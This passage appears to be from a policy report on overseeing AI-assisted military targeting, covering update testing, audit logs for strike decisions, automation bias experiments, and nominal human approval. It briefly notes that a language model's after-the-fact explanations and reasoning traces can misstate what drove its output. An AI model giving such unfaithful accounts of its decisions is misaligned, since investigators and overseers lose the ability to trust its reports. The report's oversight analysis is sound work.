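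Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the reorganisation abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its closure may be the most relevant loss for AI, unless another unit took over the work.

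GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It reported a risk that fielded systems would have undetected faults, but no confirmed case. The remaining staff also have an interest in arguing for more colleagues. But the office missed a deadline from Congress to report on how the cuts had affected its work, so there is little official evidence to counter the reported risk.

Fast-moving programmes are the hardest to oversee. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for fielding new equipment quickly. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. Maven may still have been tested, since it was not yet a program of record and any tests may have been classified.

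The same report sets out plans to rewrite the test manuals, combine contractor, developmental and operational testing, and use data from systems already in operation. The operational data would make drift much easier to detect. Combining the tests could save time, but a smaller office will find it harder to check the contractor's results. Outsiders also have less information. According to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

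### Testing a model that changes every month

The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves little time for trials with users. A model that changes monthly would go through about four versions between Scarlet Dragon exercises. No force can run a full operational test of every version, but it can combine several smaller tests.

An automated regression test runs the old test cases on the new version and compares the results one by one. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 960. The new model may have fixed 40 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. If 20 of the new mistakes involve launchers in snow, the force should keep the old version for the winter, even though its total score is lower. A language model's answers vary, so testers can ask it each question several times and check whether each summary includes a warning that they know is in the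 source.

Software can test an updated model overnight, but only on problems that somebody has already thought of. The force should keep adding cases from the field to the test, and the developers must not train on them. Users also need a short trial of the new model, because staff who have learned that the old one mistakes fuel trucks for launchers won't expect the new one to mistake buses for them.

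The next step is a limited release, in which one headquarters uses the new version and the others keep the old one. This limits the harm from a fault but may not reveal it. If a new fault affects 1 case in 500 and the headquarters handles 200 cases during the trial, there is only a 33 percent chance that the fault occurs. It takes about 1,500 cases to raise that chance to 95 percent, and somebody still has to notice the fault when it occurs.

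Much of the delay comes from security approval, not from these tests. Getting software approved for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article proposes faster, provisional security approvals for models that change often, and a separate, compulsory test of whether the model does its job. This seems right, because a model can be secure enough for the network and still mistake buses for launchers.

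The tests need people and equipment independent of the supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon lead its own tests and continue them after purchase. Congress has authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but War on the Rocks reported in August 2026 that neither existed, although the deadlines had passed. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including repeated testing and continuous input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had not acted on any of the recommendations by August.

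For a model that summarises maintenance reports, an overnight regression test may be enough, and 30 days is a reasonable target. For a model that nominates targets, the force should keep the old version until the new one has passed a trial with users, even if that takes several months. The old model may well be less accurate, but its users know many of its faults and can work around them. The exception is an old model with a dangerous fault that the new version fixes. In that case, if the trial can't happen quickly, the force can switch the old model off for the affected cases and have analysts do that work by hand.

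## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

Tests measure how often a system fails, but after a strike on the wrong building, investigators have to find out what happened in that one case. By then, someone may have corrected the database entry, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the officer who approved the strike may misremember what was on her screen. The audit trail therefore has to capture the database entry, the model version and what the officer saw at the time of the decision.

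The record of a target nomination should include the inputs with their dates, the model and software versions, the settings and prompts, and the output exactly as it appeared on screen. It should also show which warnings appeared and who dismissed them, who approved the target, how long they looked at the file, and their reasons.

Most systems already store parts of this record, but in separate places. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions and found none that covered the model, the rules applied to its output, the links to other systems and the human oversight in one record. He was arguing for his own format, but the same gap is plausible in targeting, where the image model, the target database and the map may each keep a separate log. A shared case number that every system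 attaches to its entries would solve much of the problem.

Somebody also has to make sure the logs fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which discusses AI agents that carry out long chains of actions, gives this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. In a system like Maven, that could be either the Pentagon or its supplier, so the contract should say which is responsible.

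### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose that on the morning of 9 June, the software recommends a building as an enemy radio relay station, a targeting officer approves it, and an aircraft destroys it. The building was the office of a farming cooperative, because the enemy had removed its radios a year earlier. The log contains these entries:

| Field | Entry in the log | Question nobody can answer without it |
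|---|---|---|
| Input records and dates | Function last verified 27 months ago; image taken 3 days ago | Was the evidence out of date on 9 June? |
| Model and software versions | Language model version 4.2, installed 8 days ago | Did an update cause the error, and which other files did it affect? |
| Settings and prompt | "List enemy communications sites near the bridge with current evidence" | Did the officer ask for the wrong thing? |
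| Output as displayed | "Radio relay station. Evidence current to 6 June" | What did the officer have in front of her? |
| Warnings | "Function overdue for review", dismissed after 2 seconds | Did she ignore a warning or never get one? |
| Approver | Duty targeting officer, with authority delegated by the commander | Did she have the power to approve it? |
| Viewing time | File open for 41 seconds, image not opened | Could she have checked the evidence? |
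| Reason | "Confirmed by current imagery" | What justification did she give at the time? |

The owner of the entry had missed a review. The language model then applied the image's date to the whole file, so a 27-month-old classification looked three days old. A warning contradicted the summary, but the officer dismissed it within two seconds and cited an image she hadn't opened. Investigators can also rerun her prompt on the previous version of the model. If that version keeps the two dates separate, the update probably caused the misleading summary, and staff need to recheck every file from the last eight days.

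A signed form would contain only the officer's name and her reason. An inquiry with only that form would probably conclude that she had misread an image. It might send her for retraining and leave the overdue entries and the faulty summaries in place.

Some of these fields are easy to store badly. If somebody corrects a database entry the day after the strike, a link to it no longer shows what the officer saw, so the system must save a copy or the database must keep its old versions. The viewing time is only an upper limit on how long the officer spent reading, since she may have been on the phone for part of it. It also doesn't reflect anything she learned in a briefing the day before.

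*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. Replaying the 9 June case might produce the same misleading summary, which would show only that the software behaves consistently. To judge the decision, investigators also need the rules in force that day, such as the maximum age for a building's classification.

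The warnings field would settle whether Maven's users saw the warnings about old intelligence, which is the main dispute about Minab. In March 2026, 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI had played in selecting targets and whether US planners had used Maven, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). With a complete log, staff could answer both questions within hours.

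### Why a model's explanation is not a record

If an investigator asks the language model after the event why it recommended the building, the answer is a new output, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the original recommendation. For example, the answer might cite recent imagery showing antennas on the roof, whether or not the antennas had any effect on the recommendation.

Investigators can run a better test if the inputs were saved. They can rerun the request 20 times without the image, and another 20 times with the building's function changed to "unknown". Suppose the building stays on the list in 19 of the runs without the image but in only one of the runs with the function changed. In that case, the recommendation depended on the old database entry, and the explanation about antennas was wrong.

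This test shows which input mattered but not how the model processed it. Solozobov accepts that his own format has a similar limit. For a machine-learning model, it records the circumstances and authorisation of an output but not the model's internal reasoning.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging these reasoning traces. They can contain useful clues, such as a mention of a document that the final summary leaves out, but they can also omit whatever determined the answer, so the log should label them as model output.

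### Checking a random sample

If investigators open the log only after a disaster, they will miss the errors that nobody reported. Auditors should also check a random sample of all decisions, including those that seemed to go well.

Suppose she checks 300 cases and finds no errors. As in system testing, she can then be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce a sample with no errors only 4.9 percent of the time (0.99^300). A single error in the sample would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent. At half an hour per case, the check takes 150 hours, or roughly a month for one person.

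A limit of 1 percent would still allow for as many as 130 wrong targets among the 13,000 that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign. The limit also applies only to the overall mix of cases. If 270 of the 300 cases were vehicles and 30 were buildings, the auditor could conclude only that fewer than about 10 percent of the building nominations were wrong, so buildings need their own sample.

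The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, finding no errors in 300 cases puts the error rate below about 2 percent instead of 1. If she relies on the same database as the staff, she will miss outdated entries, as the reviews before the Minab strike did, so she needs evidence from outside the file. The force can measure what share of errors she catches by adding cases with known errors to her sample.

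Hospitals provide some evidence that logs can reveal faults that users don't notice. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of a logging standard in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. One deployment, in an intensive care unit in Bern, was a model that warns doctors when a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. The system produced 223,840 records on 212 patients in 114 days. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5 percent of all alarms came in the first hour. The unit stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

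The log also revealed a fault invisible at the bedside. As a patient's latest laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22, the model's risk estimate fell, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A targeting staff could search its log for a similar pattern by comparing the software's confidence with the age of the records behind it. Checking the software against outcomes would be harder, though, because a headquarters may never learn who was inside a building it hit, whereas a hospital usually finds out within hours whether a patient got worse.

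### Who may read the log, and for how long

A commander needs her own unit's log the same day, for example to spot a shift that dismisses every warning. Inspectors need access to the logs of many units without asking each commander for permission. A legislature mostly needs the findings, plus enough of the underlying record to check them. A court needs the entries on one case and proof that nobody has altered them.

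To provide that proof, the system can store in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint. Solozobov notes that a classic design of this kind reveals changes to entries written before an intruder gained control, but can't stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards. Having another office hold a second copy removes much of that risk.

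Secrecy makes sharing harder, because a log that contains an intercepted call is as secret as the call. But the most useful facts about the 9 June case reveal no source: the classification was 27 months old, and the officer dismissed a warning after two seconds. If the system stores these fields separately from the images and intercepts, staff can release them much more easily. Somebody still has to review them first, since even viewing times could help an enemy work out how fast a headquarters makes decisions.

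Congress has had trouble getting even the findings on Minab. A Senate defence bill filed in June would limit the defence secretary to 25 percent of his travel funds until he submits unredacted investigations of several strikes, with "all relevant supporting documents", according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the Minab findings. The Straits Times' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* reports that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. The Senate wording could arguably cover system logs, but the House provision on the final report probably would not.

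The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, though it exempts purely military systems. Six months would be far too short for targeting records. The Pentagon had not published its Minab investigation after nine months, and the analyst's remark about the site was seven years old on the day of the strike. Many countries set no time limit on prosecuting war crimes.

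A force could keep the logs of maintenance forecasts for one year and those of strikes for 30 years. It should also keep the nominations that staff rejected, because otherwise nobody can work out how often reviewers turn down a recommendation. Storage is a minor cost, since 13,000 strikes would fit on a single large hard drive if each case took one gigabyte, including a short video clip. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the retention policy in the log itself, which helps a later reader tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap.

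An official system can't record work that people do outside it. In October 2026, two senior House Democrats told the White House to preserve every prompt that President Trump and his staff had typed into AI chatbots, and the outputs. TIME had reported that Trump asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, weeks before US forces captured him. The White House says it preserves all the records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). If an officer asks a chatbot a targeting question on her own phone, the force may have no record of it.

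### What the contract has to secure

A supplier that runs the model may hold much of the record. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that the user may then be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed, changed or refused an answer. They want the state to control the logs and the choice of model version, and to treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their paper is conceptual and includes no tests, but the order to remove Claude from Maven makes the concern practical. Investigators can rerun an old request only if somebody has kept a working copy of the model version that handled it.

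The contract should therefore give the force ownership of the logs and the right to show them to inspectors and courts. The logs should be in a format the force can read without the supplier's software. The contract should also require notice of every change to the model, including changes to hidden instructions and filters. The force also needs the right to stay on one version or return to an earlier one.

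Training data is harder to obtain because commercial suppliers guard it closely, but a force can at least demand a description of it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes an "AI bill of materials" to accompany each model that one US service passes to another. Its seven parts describe the model, its training and test data, how the developers produced it, any components from elsewhere, the software it depends on, the results of simulated attacks, and the government's rights to each component.

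Courtney, a US Navy officer, notes that the government often accepts a supplier's commercial licence, which can restrict a model to one programme or group of users, instead of negotiating rights to use it for any government purpose. He acknowledges that stricter terms would put off some suppliers, but does not estimate the cost.

The contract must also specify who is responsible for bad data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven. That is reasonable for the content of an entry, which government analysts write. But a supplier that designs the display should be responsible if the screen hides an entry's date or, as in the 9 June case, shows the wrong one. This division of responsibility should also appear in the training and on the screen, because few operators will read the contract.

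### Two reviews of how the Pentagon buys AI

Maven's early contracts lacked some of the most basic terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, four of them at the Pentagon, along with 44 contracts and agreements. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. It then couldn't hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliverables. Later contracts included more specific requirements and terms on data ownership.

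Maven officials also struggled to work out which data rights they needed, and still wanted more training after a two-day meeting on the subject. In a civilian case, the disaster agency FEMA couldn't share a model's damage assessments with its partners because it hadn't secured the rights when it awarded the contract. None of the four agencies required its staff to record such lessons, and the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to start requiring this. The sample isn't representative, so it can't show how common these problems are.

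In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the rules would prompt a programme office to ask for the right things. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. One programme recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and the other uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance for the targeting programme in five areas as "Explicit", "Partial" or "Absent".

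Only testing was rated "Explicit", and only because the assessment included supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office. Data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight were all rated "Partial". For the flight planner, the assessment found the same body of guidance generally sufficient.

The guidance doesn't clearly require a record that links each fielded version of a system to its data, training settings, model files and software. This gap matters most to investigators. Without such a record, a programme office might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from poisoned data, a compromised model or an ordinary software attack. IAPS points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems, so it doesn't fill the gap.

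The ratings are one analyst's judgements of written rules, and nobody checked them against real programmes. The list of documents dates from November 2025, before Hegseth's January strategy. Where the rules are rated "Partial", a capable office can still demand a full record, but only if it knows what to ask for. GAO's account of the early Maven contracts suggests that offices can't be assumed to know this.

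### Objections to keeping such detailed records

Keeping these records adds work for users, but software can capture seven of the eight fields automatically, so the user has to supply only the reason. If that takes 20 seconds, recording reasons for 340 targets a day would take the whole staff less than two hours in total. The delay matters more when a decision is urgent. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, describes a commander with 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation that she "cannot fully audit". Typing a reason would take more than a fifth of that time. Speaking it would be faster. A reason recorded within the hour is also better than none, though people tend to tidy up their reasons afterwards.

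Less serious uses need less detailed records. Solozobov suggests a brief record for every event, more context for some, and a full record for high-stakes decisions. By that standard, a mechanic wouldn't have to explain why he inspected a gearbox.

A complete log is also a security risk, because it would show an enemy what the force knows and what evidence leads to a strike. That risk justifies restricting access, but it is a weak reason to keep no log, since the target files already contain most of the same secrets. In the system that Noori and colleagues tested, software sends its entries through a write-only connection. Units near the front should send their entries to the rear and delete the local copies, in case the enemy captures a laptop.

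Defensive record-keeping is harder to prevent. People who expect an inquiry will write with the inquiry in mind. Staff may paste "Confirmed by current imagery" into every file and raise their real doubts only by telephone. If commanders judge staff by their viewing times, staff will leave files open while they do something else. Some officers may reject sound targets because only an approval can get them into trouble.

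A force can reduce defensive record-writing by using routine samples to fix procedures rather than punish individuals, much as military aviation separates safety investigations from disciplinary ones. Some defensiveness will remain because the force can't promise that a court will never see the log. Auditors can also compare the written reasons with what people did. If the same sentence appears in 200 files, or a written reason cites an image that nobody opened, they have found a problem with the review.

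Finding a problem in the records doesn't fix it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that under EU law, logging can support human oversight but doesn't satisfy the duty to provide it. In the 9 June case, a complete log was running, but the officer still approved the target after 41 seconds without opening the image.

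## Why human approval becomes nominal

In the 9 June example, the log records that an officer approved a target after 41 seconds without opening the image, but not why. She may have had 60 more files to get through, known that her commander disliked refusals, or assumed that somebody else had checked the image. An inspector has to tell these causes apart, because giving an officer more time for each file won't help if she is afraid to refuse.

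### Five causes and their signs

The simplest cause is too little time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Cooper as writing in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot, while AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds. A headquarters can use the time it saves to check targets or to process more of them. For example, if a proper check takes ten minutes, four reviewers who each work ten hours a day can check 240 files a day. At 340 files, the daily average in the Iran campaign, they have about seven minutes per file, and at 1,000 they have less than two and a half.

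A refusal rate that falls as the queue grows is a sign that reviewers have too little time. If they refuse 6 percent of building nominations on quiet days and 1 percent on busy days, workload is probably influencing their decisions. The inspector should compare refusal rates for similar targets, since busy days may bring easier ones.

An officer with plenty of time may still have no evidence independent of the machine. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95 of 100 targets, and she sees only its summary and its confidence score. However conscientious she is, she can't tell the 5 wrong ones from the rest, so if she refuses some at random, she will turn down on average 19 valid targets for every wrong one.

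Language models can hide this problem. CSET warns that they can make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. A fluent explanation also looks like independent evidence. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) adds that software can narrow the options before a commander knows there is a choice to make. The commander then can't consider the targets or plans that the software excluded.

An inspector can detect missing evidence by asking reviewers what information available to them would have made them refuse. If they can't name anything outside the software's output, and the log shows that they opened no other source, the approval was nominal, however long the review took.

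Other reviewers have the time and the evidence but no practical authority to refuse. Approval may take one click, while refusal requires a written justification and a call to an impatient general. The War on the Rocks essay attributes this to doctrine, command climate and the criteria for evaluating staff, which can lead everyone to treat judgement as a delay to be minimised. An organisation may also trust a machine over people who have contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system, which didn't use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British post offices.

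The inspector should track what happens to refused targets. If 18 of 20 are resubmitted unchanged the next day and another officer approves them, refusing a target only delays its approval. If officers never refuse a target, that is weaker evidence that approval is nominal, because the files may have been good.

Reviewers also lose skill through disuse. In 2009, ice on an Air France airliner caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Confusing alarms contributed, but the crash also raised concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice flying in difficult conditions. An analyst who no longer builds target files by hand could similarly become worse at spotting bad ones.

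More accurate software can make human review less careful. A reviewer who reads 200 files a week sees ten errors a week if 1 file in 20 is wrong, but only one every five weeks if 1 in 1,000 is wrong, so she soon stops expecting any. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, noticed the effect in himself when he tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

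An inspector can detect lost skill by having staff build a few files without the software and comparing the results with their earlier work. Newer staff may have no earlier work to compare, because they never learned to build files by hand.

Responsibility can spread over so many approvers that nobody feels obliged to check. Suppose five people must approve each target, and each would miss 30 percent of the wrong ones. If all five check independently, about 2 of every 1,000 wrong targets get through. If only the first one checks and the other four rely on her signature, 300 get through, even though all four followed the procedure.

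If later approvers almost never refuse what the first approver passed, they may be relying on her, or she may be very good at the job. The inspector can find out which by asking each approver what they personally checked. If nobody mentions checking the building's current use, the five signatures provide no protection against an outdated entry about it.

### Experiments with soldiers and civilians

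Most of these causes lie in how a headquarters organises its work. Experiments have mainly tested the narrower question of whether individuals accept a machine's advice too readily.

The largest recent experimental study of military personnel suggests that they don't automatically defer to AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a close replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's advice reduced the aversion.

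A researcher describing what appears to be the same study for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. The researcher also rightly complains that people often claim there is automation bias in targeting without giving evidence. The study is a good reason not to assume that soldiers will approve whatever software recommends.

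A lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. A reviewer who becomes equally suspicious of right and wrong recommendations will approve fewer strikes without getting any better at telling them apart. Explanations that lead people to accept more good advice may also lead them to accept more bad advice. It is also hard for an experiment to reproduce the pressure reviewers face when a general wants 1,000 targets by morning.

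In a May 2025 experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

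In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of switching to wrong AI advice, compared with 18 percent for civilians. The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but those are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested, which is how a commander would want them to behave.

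Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds and civilians in 45 percent. These figures probably overstate aversion to AI advice, because the study counts an unchanged answer as a rejection whenever the AI was right. The cadet rounds seem to include many in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change, since the 516 rounds analysed are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (about 524).

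The cadets were volunteers on an introductory course, not experienced officers, and the study can't show that training caused the difference. It also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they overlook a problem the machine fails to flag, which is the error some officials say Maven's users made before the Minab strike.

The civilians came from a larger sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that sample, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than those with the least or the most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most.

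*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

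The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, they still changed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 percent in the second (423 people). In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. Making the robot look less human had little effect. People who had first seen civilians were somewhat less likely to change their answer than those who had first seen enemies.

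Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble military procedure. Participants could check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory, and those who switched had been less confident initially. The experiment is therefore a fairly good model of a reviewer without independent evidence, but a poor one of an analyst who can reopen the image. The West Point results also suggest that people with military training are less easily swayed, at least on a simple task with a checkable answer.

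On the other hand, none of these participants had been awake for 20 hours or had a superior waiting for the answer. So the civilian experiments are better for identifying when people defer to a machine than for predicting how often a trained staff will. The type of software matters too. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one military AI system don't always apply to another. Similarly, a test with aircraft silhouettes reveals little about how officers read a language model's summary.

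People's statements about their own trust are an even weaker guide. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody who received the robot's advice described following it blindly, but people rarely notice when they do.

### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces had decades of experience with highly automated weapons before the current AI systems, as CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) notes in its preface. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track incoming aircraft and missiles. Both can fire on their own under human supervision or wait for a person to order the shot. A CSET study by Kahn and colleagues compares the different ways the two services have used them.

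Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. This made some sense against ballistic missiles, which leave operators very little time. Critics said crews trained through rote drills instead of practising judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust the system.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing on a wrongly identified target. The operator could have refused, but had little time and training that rewarded quick reactions. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures that included poor displays and software,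 so automation bias was only part of the cause.

The Navy gives people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact on an Aegis ship's radar, and they can do so by hand even when the automatic functions are on. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. It also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct response, so sailors who doubted the equipment could still treat a civilian aircraft as hostile.

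The comparison is good evidence that doctrine and training shape how people use nearly identical machines. It can't show which approach is safer, because serious accidents are rare and the two services face different threats.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In Gaza, Israeli forces have used a system called Lavender to search large databases of suspected fighters and recommend targets. Israeli journalists reported in 2024, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a recommendation before authorising a strike. The Israeli military rejected that account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

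Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the logs.

The second explanation isn't entirely reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander accepts anyone the software rates as at least 90 percent likely to be a fighter, and that 95 percent of the people who meet this threshold are fighters. A list of 1,000 names will then include about 50 people who aren't. A reviewer who only confirms that each rating meets the threshold won't find any of them, however long she spends on each name.

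In that case, one commander made the real decision for all 1,000 people when he chose the threshold. Even if he chose it carefully, the review of each name is still nominal. Similarly, when procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the failure to senior command rather than individual psychology. An inspector should therefore find out who set the threshold, on what evidence, and whether anyone lowered it when the force ran short of targets.

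### Rejecting good advice

People can also cause a disaster by overruling a machine that is right. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship a year earlier.

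The strikes on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the Kunduz hospital show that human targeting without AI is not a safe baseline either. Staff who dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm may leave a civilian building on the target list.

The harm from rejecting a machine's advice depends on what it recommended. An officer who rejects a recommended strike may spare civilians or leave an enemy launcher able to kill her own troops. Dismissing a warning about civilians risks killing them. The aversion to machine advice in the Israeli experiments was strongest where collateral damage was high, so some of it may have been sound caution. Inspectors should count rejected strike recommendations and dismissed warnings separately, because a single measure of "trust in AI" would not distinguish them.

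Refused strikes are likely to get less scrutiny, since people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A wrong strike leaves a destroyed building, but if an officer turns down a good target, such as an enemy launcher, the only record may be a line in a log. Any soldiers the launcher later kills will probably appear in a different report.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

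Officials often answer these concerns by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person must approve the machine's output before it takes effect. IAPS argues that decision-support systems have escaped much policy scrutiny because people wrongly assume they preserve human judgement. But having a person in the loop does not ensure that her review is substantive. The Patriot operators who confirmed wrongly identified targets were in the loop, and so was the crew of the Vincennes.

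Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that, in a perfect world, handing technical detail to software would give people more time for strategic and legal choices. That may well happen in a headquarters that reserves the time for those choices. But some legal choices depend on the technical details, such as whether a building is a barracks or a school.

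Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are catching errors. If the software is wrong on 1 percent of targets, a reviewer who sees 340 in a day and makes no mistakes will reject three or four. A reviewer who rejects four at random will have almost the same approval rate but will probably catch none of the errors. An inspector can tell the two reviewers apart only by knowing which targets were wrong.

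## Arranging the review so that a person decides

A force first has to arrange the work so that a careful reviewer has a fair chance of finding an error. Some ways of doing this are supported by experiments and others mostly by arithmetic, but staff under pressure can get around all of them. The simplest way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some in an exercise and count how many they find.

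### What a person adds

Adding a person doesn't always make decisions more accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The gap was fairly small, at 0.23 on Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

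Newer systems show much the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The exact figures deserve some caution because the experiments varied widely and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated work.

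A reviewer who repeats the software's task and can overrule it may make the outcome worse if the software is better at that task. This is a reasonable argument against letting a reviewer overrule software that counts trucks in an open field. The argument is much weaker when the task is deciding what a building is used for, because the software may be using an incorrect record and the reviewer may have evidence that the software lacks. In the ICRC's view, the law also requires a human to determine whether an attack is lawful.

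Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They stress that this is a correlation, which other features of those experiments may explain. Still, it suggests that a sensible arrangement for targeting could have the software search every file for signs of civilian use, while the reviewer establishes from separate evidence what each building is currently used for.

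### A question the reviewer must answer

A reviewer can answer "Do you approve this target?" with one click, but she has to open the image to answer "What is this building used for now, and which dated evidence shows it?" To approve the target at Minab, a reviewer answering the second question would have had to write "military facility" next to a picture of a soccer pitch and painted walls.

Such questions are a type of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a decision before they can go on. Evidence on how to word them is limited. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did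 both, and a fourth had no questions.

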